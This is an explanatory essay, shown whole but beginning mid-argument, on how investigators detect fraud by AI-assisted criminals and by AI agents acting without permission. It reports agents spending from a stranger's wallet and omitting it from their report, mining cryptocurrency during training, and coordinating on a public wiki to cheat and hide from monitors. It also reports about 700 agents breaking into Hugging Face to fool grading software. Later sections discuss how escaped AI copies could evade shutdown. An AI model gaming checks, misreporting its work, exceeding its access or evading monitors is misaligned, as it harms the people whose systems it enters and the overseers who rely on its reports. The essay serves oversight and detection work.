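Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) that North Korean workers had used Claude to invent professional backgrounds, pass technical interviews and then do the work at large American companies. Some could not otherwise write basic code or communicate professionally in English, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025). North Korea used to spend years training people for these jobs, and Anthropic concluded that AI had removed that constraint.

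The IRS, by contrast, describes the workers as highly skilled. Chapman's workers got their jobs between 2020 and 2023, mostly before AI models could do much of a programmer's work, so newer recruits may be less skilled. Anthropic is also more likely to notice workers who ask for help with everything than those who ask occasionally. Its findings show that unskilled workers can hold these jobs, but not how many do.

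An employer sees finished code, which may look competent, while an AI company can see the questions the worker asked to produce it. If he asks how to answer an interviewer, how to explain a gap in an invented career and then how to do the first week's tasks, those questions are good evidence of fraud. That evidence exists only because he needs the help. The AI company can close his account, but he can open another elsewhere. He could also run a freely available model on his own computer, and then no AI company would have a record of the conversation.

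Some workers hire people for the same purpose. According to the FBI, they increasingly get jobs at Western companies and then pay freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India and Nigeria a fraction of the salary to do the work. Others pay freelancers to do the job interviews for them. A freelancer who becomes suspicious can report the arrangement, or describe it to the police later.

### What the raids achieved

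Chapman's laptop farm brought in about $5.7 million a year. That is roughly 0.7% to 2% of what all the workers are estimated to earn, so losing it can't have made much difference to North Korea. The operation in Texas was larger, but the 187 devices were few compared with some 4,000 workers, many of whom have more than one job. Researchers expected the disruption to be short-lived, according to iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers*. A month before the searches in Texas, *US Government Hired a North Korean IT Worker, FBI Investigating* (Alger, 2026) reported that a federal agency had hired a North Korean and that the FBI was looking into it.

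The raids have still made the fraud harder to run. The workers have to recruit more helpers to spread the same number of laptops over more homes, and each helper has to be paid and could talk to investigators. The workers now also pay Americans to appear on camera, take drug tests and give fingerprints, a change the FBI attributes partly to better detection. Some have hired people to go to companies or helpers' homes and make threats, and the police can arrest those people.

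An ownerless AI that took remote jobs would need many of the same things as the North Korean workers, including somebody to receive the laptop, a name to apply under and probably a bank account. Investigators could take these away without finding the AI. Losing them might hurt the AI more than it hurt North Korea. The North Korean scheme needs a person for each job or handful of jobs, but software can copy itself, so an AI might run short of helpers and identities long before it ran out of workers. Raids on homes would achieve nothing if the AI took only jobs that needed no laptop and paid in cryptocurrency.

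### Where the comparison fails

North Korean remote workers have bosses who expect them to bring in money. *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (Greig, 2026) reports that the US Treasury has sanctioned Kim Ki Hyok, who leads a group of workers in Russia and is responsible for making sure they meet their earnings targets. The money also has to get to North Korea. The Treasury accuses two Russians of laundering about $3.5 million each in cryptocurrency for a North Korean shell company, and it could identify them but not arrest them. An AI that used its wages to buy computing power could spend them where it earned them and might never need a launderer.

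Colleagues or competitors could also inform on the workers. Several North Korean government agencies fund themselves by running their own workers, and the FBI counts dozens of teams. A worker who hands over nearly all his pay and has to meet a quota has reasons to defect, and some have defected and talked to journalists. In July 2025 the United States offered rewards totalling up to $15 million for information leading to the arrest or conviction of North Koreans involved in these and other schemes. A launderer or a member of a rival team might want that money. An AI copy that shared its goal with the other copies would have no such reason to betray them.

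The North Koreans are safer than an AI would be in one respect, because governments protect them. American police can't arrest a worker in China or Russia unless that country agrees. If an ownerless AI were running on a rented server in either country, the hosting company might switch it off as soon as somebody complained, since no government would have an obvious reason to defend it. But investigators would have to find the server first, and in the Arizona case, the company that traced the laptop's traffic to China could not follow it any further.

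## One criminal with many AI agents: the theft of 600,000 card records

North Korea's scheme needs thousands of workers, as well as Americans to host their laptops. In the summer of 2026, one criminal appears to have attacked hundreds of online retailers with AI agents and no accomplices. Between 10 and 15 September alone, the operator launched 105 attacks, and the agents got into the systems of at least 27 companies. Nobody informed on the operator. Researchers learned about the attacks from a server the operator had left open to the internet.

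### What the operator left on the server

Gambit Security, a computer security company, found the campaign through this mistake, according to InternetUA's *Хакер за допомогою ШІ-агентів викрав дані понад 600 тисяч банківських карток* (2026). The operator stored tools and stolen data on the server. Sela (2026), in *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company*, used the server's contents to reconstruct the campaign, which went back to July.

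The operator had taken the details of at least 600,000 unexpired payment cards from two companies. The server also held the agents' logs and 1,951 instructions that the operator had typed to the agent coordinating the attacks. Most were a few words of Chinese, and there were only a few for each target. In one, the operator asked whether a report on a target contained anything worth doing, and in another wanted reassurance that some planted code "does not stand out". Prosecutors could use these instructions to try to prove intent, much as they could use Lichtenstein's "passport_ideas" file.

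By 25 August the operator had spent $7,005.71 on four weeks of access to AI models, and Sela estimates that the total reached $12,000 to $18,000 over the next three weeks. The average cost per scan was $25.46, according to the operator's own review of 101 completed scans. That excludes other expenses, such as servers, but it is still very cheap labour compared with the student in the invented ring, who kept $300 for moving a single payment.

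Some of Gambit's findings rely on the agents' own reports of success, which could be wrong. The researchers checked many of these reports against the stolen data and against card-stealing code they found on retailers' websites, and the reports matched. Where they could not check, they relied on the agents' claims and logs of the break-ins. The records of 57 of the 105 attacks were already gone, so there were probably more than 27 victims.

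Sela does not name the operator or report an arrest. That there was only one operator is an inference, because the logs record what was typed but not who typed it. Gambit warned many of the victims and worked with other organisations to take down the operator's servers. But InternetUA reports that, according to Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, the operator kept creating new ones. Taking down the servers without finding the operator may only have interrupted the thefts.

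In November, another security company, SOCRadar, found a second open server with agent logs and stolen cards on it (Paganini, 2026, *737,793 Payment Cards Found on Server Linked to AI-Assisted Attacks*). *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) reports that the operator had used two of the same AI programs as the September thief. Anyone can download those programs, so the overlap is weak evidence that the same person was responsible, and SOCRadar has not linked the thefts to any known group.

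Both operators were discovered because they were careless with a server. Like ACFE's solved cases, these two are weak evidence about the criminals who were not caught. Many others could be running similar operations from servers that nobody has found.

Victims can also notice an attack. In one of the September break-ins, an agent destroyed a company's data while cleaning up after itself, which would have been hard for the company to miss. *AI That Acts Alone Doesn't Decide Alone* (Parker, 2026) describes a case in which an organisation in Spain told the country's data protection agency that an outsider had used an AI agent to change personal data and look at invoices. It was the first such report the agency had received, and only the victim's account is public.

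### How Anthropic found an extortionist

In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that one person had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month and threaten to publish it. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The attacker demanded ransoms of between $75,000 and $500,000 in bitcoin. Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said one person could now do what might have taken a team of skilled criminals, according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*.

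Anthropic does not explain how it first noticed the extortionist. After discovering the operation, it banned the accounts, gave technical details to its partners and began building two new ways to detect similar behaviour. That suggests its automatic checks were not designed to catch this kind of crime, although one of them may have raised the first alarm. Its discovery of the North Korean workers is better documented. Public reporting led it to many of their accounts, and it found more by exchanging information with others. An AI company may therefore need a tip before it looks at the right account, as the FBI did before it looked at Singer's charity.

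Once Anthropic was looking, it could see that the extortionist had given Claude a file of standing instructions, which included a cover story about testing clients' security under official contracts. Companies do hire people to break into their systems, and an honest tester might have written something similar. But Claude had also analysed the victims' stolen financial records to work out how much to demand and had written the ransom notes, neither of which an honest tester would need.

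The instructions and notes that Anthropic published are simulated examples, so outsiders cannot check the originals. Anthropic benefits from being seen to catch criminals, but the case also embarrasses the company because its own product did much of the criminal's work.

### What happens when the ring shrinks

A criminal who replaces accomplices with software has fewer people to worry about. Suppose the organiser of a ring has seven accomplices, and each has a 5% chance of informing in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them informs is

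1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.30, or 30% a year.

The chance that an accomplice informs would be 5% with one accomplice and zero with none. If each accomplice had only a 1% chance of informing, the chance that at least one of the seven informed would be about 7%, and replacing them with AI agents would make much less difference. Nobody has measured the real figure, but ACFE found that frauds by groups last about as long as frauds by individuals, which is a reason to suspect that it is low.

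People who work together can also fall out. A ring of eight contains 28 pairs of people who might quarrel over money, while a lone operator has no partners to quarrel with. Once police catch one member of a ring, prosecutors may gain a witness against the others, as they did with Chetal after the Washington theft. If police caught the card thief, there would be no accomplices to testify against, but they would not need such testimony if they had the server.

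The main disadvantage of working this way is that evidence collects on one server. The card thief had to type instructions to the agents, and one machine held those instructions, a record of the costs, and the stolen cards. In a human ring, each member knows part of the scheme and keeps some of the evidence on their own phone, and members can give one another orders in person, leaving no record.

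Other people may also become involved again when the thief tries to make money from the cards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking criminal, known online as "frkoo", who used Claude while building a shop that sold stolen card records through the messaging app Telegram. Any customer could inform on the shop's owner or be an undercover officer. If customers use the cards, the cardholders may complain to their banks, which can look for a retailer where all of them had previously used their cards.

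Anthropic suspects frkoo was an affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private. Another suspected affiliate used AI agents for nearly all the work of taking data belonging to about 200 organisations. So criminals with capable agents may still join groups, though each member can do much more alone.

### AI companies as witnesses

When a criminal uses a model that runs on an AI company's computers, the company receives every request and produces every answer. If the model is working as an agent, the company can also see which tools the agent tries to use and the results. It should also have account and payment details. An accomplice is unlikely to remember a fraud in that much detail and, unlike an accomplice, the company doesn't need the offer of a shorter sentence to cooperate.

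Anthropic used such records to identify criminals' aliases, tools and targets between December 2025 and August 2026, and shared information with the authorities when it thought this appropriate. It banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, according to *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), an article by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. That is about 16 accounts a week, though one person may have had several.

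An account doesn't always identify the person using it. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters stole several victims' API keys, which are passwords that let software use a paid AI account. They used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anyone who looked up that account's owner would have found another victim. Investigators would have had the same problem if ThinkTechAct's bank account had been in the Ohio bus driver's name.

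The sophistication of an attack has also become a worse guide to who was behind it. Investigators used to suspect a government or a large group when an attack required many skilled people. Anthropic now considers that inference unreliable, because individuals with AI agents can run the same kind of attack.

The card thief divided the work among several companies' models. The coordinating agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model that the thief chose after newer ones refused. Other agents ran on Chinese models, including two from DeepSeek. The thief got access through OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models through one account. Anthropic's records could therefore show most of the thief's orders but not all of the agents' work. Vong's employers also had only a partial view, because each could see only the salary it paid.

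If a criminal runs a freely available model on his own machines, as a North Korean worker could, investigators can't get evidence from a company hosting it, which might have noticed the crime in progress and could have kept records he couldn't delete.

Without an AI company's records, investigators may still find traces of the break-in on the victims' computers, and they may be able to trace the money. The criminal's machine may also hold the agents' logs. Gambit reconstructed the card thefts from the operator's own server, so it might have learned nearly as much if the models had been running there too. But it had that server only because the operator made a mistake, whereas an AI company has its records even when a criminal is careful.

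| Signal | Who or what gave it off | Human trait behind it | Would software give it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen cards and logs on an open server | The operator's server | None | Yes, if it left a server open |
| Typed instructions | The operator | A person giving orders | Only if a person directed it |
| Requests to Claude | The AI company's records | None | Yes, unless it ran its own model |
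| Payments for AI models | The operator's account | Legal identity, if the name was real | Yes, if it bought access |
| Destroyed data | The victim's systems | None | Yes |

### AI agents in customers' bank accounts

An AI company at least knows that its model is doing the work, but a bank may not know whether a person or an agent has logged in to an account. In October, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that major American banks were finding AI agents they had not approved inside customers' accounts.

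Most of these agents were probably not committing crimes. Customers had generally given them a username and password so they could help with a task, which breaks most banks' rules. But anonymous sources told Mills that some banks had also tracked agents that phoned call centres or seemed to act without the customer's instructions. Morgan Stanley said publicly that it had not seen any "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms".

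Suppose the retired teacher has given an AI assistant her bank password so that it can pay her bills. One afternoon, someone logs in with the correct password and sends $9,000 to a new account. There are at least four explanations:

- The teacher made the payment herself.
- She asked the assistant to make it.
- The assistant made it without any instruction from her.
- A criminal's agent made it with a stolen password.

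The bank's records might look the same under all four explanations. If the bank phones the teacher, she can say whether she wanted the payment, which separates the first two explanations from the others. Investigators would probably need the assistant's logs to decide between the last two. If the logs show that the assistant did nothing that afternoon, the criminal becomes the more likely explanation.

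One bank executive told Mills that the bank struggled to distinguish one agent from another, and to tell whether a customer had authorised an agent or the agent had got into the account some other way. In June, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) had already reported a warning from two industry leaders that banks had not built their fraud and identity checks for software acting as the customer.

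This makes bank records harder to interpret. In the Minnesota case, investigators could usually assume that the person named on an account had approved its payments, unless someone had stolen or borrowed that person's identity. If many customers let agents use their accounts, more of them will be able to say truthfully that they did not make a payment, and guilty customers will be able to make the same claim.

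Several banks have started to restrict agents. Morgan Stanley is blocking them, according to people Mills spoke to, and a Chase spokesperson said customers should not give anyone their passwords. A bank that blocks agents would have reason to investigate any sign of one, but many of the agents would belong to honest customers who had ignored the rules. Mills told CBS News that "in a lot of cases, this is just going to be customers" handing over their details.

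Most banks either let agents view accounts without moving money or plan to. Banks have given budgeting apps similar access for years. If the teacher's AI assistant used this access, the bank would know it was dealing with software, and the assistant could not send the $9,000. But a criminal's agent with the teacher's password could still log in as her.

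## AI agents that acted without permission: how four incidents were discovered

AI agents have taken things on their own initiative in at least four documented incidents, involving computing power, cryptocurrency tokens, a website and another company's private data. So there is some precedent for the strangest of the four explanations for the teacher's missing $9,000, which is that her AI assistant sent the money without any instruction.

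In all four incidents, the agents were doing training exercises or tests for the companies that built them. None involved a fraud ring, no human planned the incidents, and nobody lost any savings. But they show how people discover an agent acting without permission when there is no criminal to follow.

| Incident | What the agents took | Who or what noticed first | Time until someone tied it to an agent |
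|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's ROME model | Computing power | A firewall | Not published |
| An OpenAI model and a stranger's wallet | Test tokens | An audit | 91 days |
| OpenAI agents on a German wiki | The use of a website | A moderator | Probably 4 weeks for OpenAI, 15 weeks for the public |
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | Passwords, code and private data | Hugging Face | 9 days |

### ROME and the firewall alerts

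ROME is a model that the Chinese technology company Alibaba built mainly for programming. During training, it attempted tasks on the company's servers, where it could run code, and software rewarded successful attempts.

Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from those servers, according to *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduced ROME. Some of the traffic looked like someone probing the company's internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn coins. The team assumed a setting was wrong or an outsider had broken in. Human intruders often mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines, so nothing in the alerts pointed to the model.

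The violations recurred across several training runs, with no clear pattern. The team compared the times of the alerts with the training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was running code. The logs of those episodes showed that the agent had started the activity. Its tasks included no instruction to mine and did not require mining.

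Matching times in this way can be strong evidence. Suppose an agent runs code for 10% of the day and the firewall raises six alerts. If the alerts had nothing to do with the agent, the chance that all six would fall within its working time is

0.1⁶ = 0.000001, or one in a million.

But a training server may run so many episodes that at least one is always under way. Every alert would then coincide with an episode, so matching times alone would prove very little. Alibaba's team also had a record of the commands, which is much stronger evidence.

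The agent had used chips meant for training to mine cryptocurrency, which raised the company's costs. The researchers do not say how much it mined or where the coins went. The first warning came from network traffic, and the researchers note that it did not come from the usual training metrics. Comparing the agent's computing use with its allotment might also have exposed the mining.

### The spending an OpenAI model left out of its report

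On 26 June 2026, an OpenAI research model was updating an app for trading cryptocurrency. Its task included getting the code to run on Sepolia, a version of the Ethereum blockchain that developers use for testing. Sepolia charges fees in test tokens, which have little real-world value. The model had no tokens and no permission to spend any.

*A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes an agent that failed to get free tokens and then checked 362 wallets whose recovery phrases, which work like passwords, were already public. The agent paid the fees from one of these wallets, finished its task and left the spending out of its final report. OpenAI found out on 25 September, when it audited earlier runs.

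This incident is the most like fraud of the four, because the model spent from someone else's wallet and then gave an incomplete account of its work. Other people were also least likely to notice this one, because the wallet's owner lost almost nothing and anyone who read only the model's report would have seen a finished task. The blockchain recorded the payment, but a payment made with the recovery phrase looks the same whether or not the owner approved it.

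The audit could find the spending because OpenAI still had the logs after 91 days. The logs also contained the model's reasoning, which addressed whether it was allowed to use the account and concluded that the spending was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value. Prosecutors rarely get such a direct record of what a human defendant was thinking at the time. Grigera Naón reports that OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring to all model activity, with an immediate alert if a model goes online without permission.

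### A wiki moderator who saw spam

DseWiki is a German-language wiki about programming that anyone can edit. It had received about 20 edits in the decade before AI agents began posting on it on 24 May 2026. OpenAI had given the agents timed research tasks on the web, and the agents used the wiki to share answers with one another, as well as tips on cheating and hiding their actions from human monitors.

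A moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and began deleting them as spam, according to the timeline in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026). The agents made about 13,000 more edits in the week from 16 June. When they noticed that pages were disappearing, they made backup copies. The activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst at the start of July.

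The moderator took nine days to notice that something was wrong, but apparently had no reason to think that OpenAI was involved. Only OpenAI's involvement went unnoticed until late August, although The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* reports that nobody noticed until then.

Four researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, made that connection after searching the internet for traces of AI agents. They asked an AI model what kinds of website agents might be able to post on, and its suggestions included old wikis. The moderator had deleted many of the pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). They published their findings on 4 September, 103 days after the first post.

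Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". The names are weak evidence of OpenAI's involvement, since anyone can choose them. The researchers also found that the activity ended abruptly after visits to the wiki from internet addresses linked to OpenAI. tbreak dates those visits to 21 June. A prankster would have had much more trouble arranging the visits than choosing the names.

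OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, and did not say when it learned of it. If its staff were behind the visits on 21 June, the company knew about eleven weeks before the public did. Reuters' anonymous sources said that officials had known for "weeks" and that some colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one.

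The operator of an unauthorised agent may therefore have both the best evidence and a reason to withhold it, like the companies in ACFE's study that did not report fraud because they feared bad publicity. No American law required OpenAI to disclose the incident, according to Nolan. In the European Union, providers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within two days for the most serious. The European Commission said it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when.

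### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Many agents given those tasks looked for ways to fool the software that marked their answers, and came to believe that Hugging Face's systems might contain clues about how the marking software worked.

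About 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the three investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They took passwords and other credentials, four private collections of code and some private data. None of it improved their scores. Many already had an answer that would have passed, but they wrongly believed the marking software would check how they got it.

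OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that the company had several earlier warnings:

| Date in 2026 | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an earlier message board and going online without permission | The leaders who handled the July alert did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool reported suspicious scanning inside the research network | Staff traced it to the test and advised that the test need not stop |
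| 4–5 July | Agents' activity crashed an internal system, and staff found that someone had taken control of it | Staff took the system offline and rebuilt it, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | None |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in by an unknown attacker | The next day, OpenAI asked as a customer whether its own data was safe |
| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual use of internal accounts | Staff began an investigation |
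| 20 July | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |

By 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's staff knew that the agents were misusing an internal system and which test they came from. The staff decided not to act. Officials in Minnesota likewise had good reasons to doubt the meal claims but kept paying them.

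Hugging Face had locked the agents out by 13 July, within about two days of the first break-in, but most of them had already stopped. A large group stopped all at once early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why. Detection may have contributed little to ending the attack.

The two companies solved the case by comparing their findings. OpenAI had found that its agents held Hugging Face users' credentials. Hugging Face was looking for an unknown thief and had already replaced two of those credentials because the thief had taken them. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI system and an outside storage account that the agents had used. The name alone could have meant that the thief had broken into OpenAI as well.

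Once the investigators had the agents' records, they could work out who had done what in far more detail than is usual in a human ring, where connecting a username to a person may require a seized phone or a careless screen recording. The agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files under names they chose for themselves. Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and searched about 1,300 transcripts for the agents that wrote them. They concluded that their collection included the agents that wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages.

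OpenAI also has software that reads its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running on these tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The company improved the software using what it learned from this incident, so the estimate may be too generous.

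### Whether any agent reported the others

Wijk and colleagues used AI to search all their transcripts for agents that told a human about the others' conduct or considered doing so. They found none that tried and between three and six that considered it. Some of those agents reasoned that reporting was not their task. Others saw no obvious way to reach a human and did not look for one.

Other agents objected without telling anyone outside the group. According to OpenAI, some read the messages, decided the attack was unethical and left. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and another vetoed the idea as manipulation. A few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

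Objectors were also rare. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it, including some that had recognised it was outside their task. Many also helped agents with different tasks for no benefit to themselves, and some ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances of passing. In a prisoner's dilemma, copies with a common goal have a reason to stay silent. These agents had separate tasks but often behaved as if they shared one, though nobody tested whether they would stay loyal if offered a bargain.

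A human conspiracy of this size would almost certainly have leaked. If each of 1,200 people had a 1% chance of informing, independently of the others, the chance that nobody would inform is

0.99¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000006, or about six in a million.

The calculation does not work for the agents because they were not independent. About 95% of those in the attack were copies of one research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of another, GPT-5.6 Sol. If training had left the main model with no inclination to report, its copies would probably all lack it. Their silence is therefore closer to one or two observations than to 1,200, and it is weak evidence of how a different model would behave. A company could give its agents a simple way to report, as many employers give their staff a hotline. The proposals to reward agents for informing assume they have one.

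The investigators could have missed something. They spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. They had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search it, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have noticed any.

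Critics quoted by Nolan had broader objections. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said OpenAI's terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. David Krueger of the University of Montreal pointed out that groups like METR need to stay on good terms with the company to keep their access. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge considering whether their report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but they stand by its conclusions.

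### Tips from people who use AI agents

Even if AI agents do not report one another, their users can report them. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study by researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examines conversations with AI systems that users had posted on X (formerly Twitter) for evidence of misbehaviour. These posts are the nearest equivalent to the tips from customers and employees that expose much workplace fraud.

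The researchers collected posts that mentioned AI and possible misbehaviour and included either a screenshot or a link to the conversation. They screened the posts, scored each report from 0 to 9 for strength of evidence, kept those scoring at least 5, and merged reports of the same event. From more than 183,420 transcripts posted between October 2025 and March 2026, they identified 698 incidents, or about one per 260 transcripts.

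"Scheming" here means secretly pursuing a goal that the user or developer does not share. The 698 incidents also include related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction, so the total is not a count of deceptions or frauds. In some cases, coding agents got around rules against deleting files and destroyed important ones. The researchers found no catastrophic incidents.

There were 4.9 times as many incidents in the last month as in the first. Posts discussing scheming grew only 1.7-fold, so greater interest in the subject probably doesn't explain the whole rise. Relative to the number of those posts, incidents still rose 2.9-fold. But people were also giving agents more work, which would produce more incidents even if agents misbehaved at the same rate per task, and the study cannot show what that rate was.

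The researchers recognise that screenshots can be faked, but they consider the shared links reliable. A more serious limit for fraud detection is that users can post only what they see. Someone who read only the OpenAI model's final report would have had nothing to post about the wallet. A criminal who uses agents to steal has no reason to publish the conversation, and an ownerless AI might have no user.

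### Why these cases make detection look easier than it is

In all four incidents, the agents ran on an identifiable company's computers. Alibaba could match its firewall alerts to its own training records, and OpenAI could search old logs. Among the outsiders, the wiki's moderator saw spam and Hugging Face saw an intruder, but neither publicly identified the culprit. A victim can notice harm without the perpetrator's records, but in these cases identifying the responsible agents required evidence or an admission from the operator.

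The agents also did little to hide from people. Many on the wiki used OpenAI's name. Those that attacked Hugging Face disguised some of what they uploaded, but the investigators found very little reasoning about avoiding human attention. They did find agents trying to deceive the marking software, and about 7% of the transcripts contained at least one false record of an agent's actions. These were small, obvious tests, and the investigators could not rule out having missed subtler ones. Written reasoning may also become less useful, because according to Nolan, OpenAI found that the reasoning of its newer model Astra revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour.

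METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue that predates the Hugging Face attack, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. But like ACFE's survey, the catalogue includes only cases that somebody caught, and METR says that much more severe ones may exist.

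People have found more cases when they looked for them. Fortune (2026) reported that within days of the report on DseWiki, searches had found 12 more websites that OpenAI's agents had reached, with activity before and after the period the researchers first studied. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who kept finding new ones. Later in September, the nonprofit Transluce reported that OpenAI agents had tried to hack public databases and an Australian government website while doing basic research tasks. By mid-October, OpenAI's public list of misbehaviour by its models had 19 entries.

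Two independent searches can give a rough idea of how many cases remain hidden. Suppose a company's audit finds 20 incidents, outside researchers find 10, and 4 are on both lists. The audit found 4 of the researchers' 10, or 40%. If it was equally likely to find any other incident, its 20 discoveries are 40% of the total:

total incidents ≈ 20 ÷ 0.4 = 50.

The two searches together found 26 different incidents, which leaves about 24 that neither found. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The method fails if there are incidents that neither search could detect. For example, an agent that kept no logs and posted nothing in public would be missing from both the audit and the researchers' list.

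### Whether investigators could find an ownerless AI

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a case of an ownerless AI. In the worst incidents in METR's catalogue, agents only came close to doing what a minimal rogue deployment would require. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used other people's computers to relay commands and store files, but the models ran at OpenAI, which could switch them off.

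METR argued in 2024 that authorities would struggle to shut down an AI model that had escaped its developer's control. In METR's scenario, copies of the model earn money, partly through online fraud, and run on many small groups of machines in different places. If investigators found one group, the others would keep working. METR thought competent agents could probably keep most of the groups hidden.

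Suppose there are 50 groups and investigators have a 90% chance of finding each one within a year. If the chances are independent, the probability of finding all 50 is

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005, or about one in 200.

On average, though, investigators would find 45 of the 50. Whether that counts as success depends on how quickly the other five could replace the 45, which would require doubling a little over three times. That might take years if new machines are expensive and suppliers are alert. But if the operation can easily buy machines with stolen money, investigators could remove most of it every year without ever eliminating it.

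The groups' chances of staying hidden may not be independent, because copies that work together need some way to communicate. When OpenAI found the message board its agents had used, investigators got a record of hundreds of agents. The researchers who found DseWiki got thousands of posts from one site. Copies that never communicated would be harder to find, but each would have to earn its own money and solve its own problems. They would also need far more computing power than it takes to post on a wiki, and somebody would have to supply it.

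The events of July 2026 give some support to METR's argument. OpenAI knew on 20 July which models were responsible, and it had every record and legal right it needed to remove them. It reported that all work with that family of models had been shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July it found another version still running. Before the clean-up began, agents running a different model had found keys that the first group left behind and used them to regain control of an internal system. Switching off the original agents would not have disabled those keys. Investigators working on other people's computers in several countries would presumably take much longer.

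METR's more recent finding that agents could not make a rogue deployment robust is evidence to the contrary, but it predates the Hugging Face attack. In that attack, agents coordinated for days and gained more control over other companies' systems than earlier incidents might have led people to expect, though they still depended on OpenAI for the computers that ran them. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the investigators, describes the attack as a major warning that might be the last.

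The lack of confirmed cases is also weaker evidence than it seems. For three months, most people could have seen OpenAI's agents on DseWiki only as spam on an old website. If an ownerless AI phoned the retired teacher and took her $9,000, she would report a caller who claimed to be from her bank, and the police would probably add her report to their other unsolved frauds.
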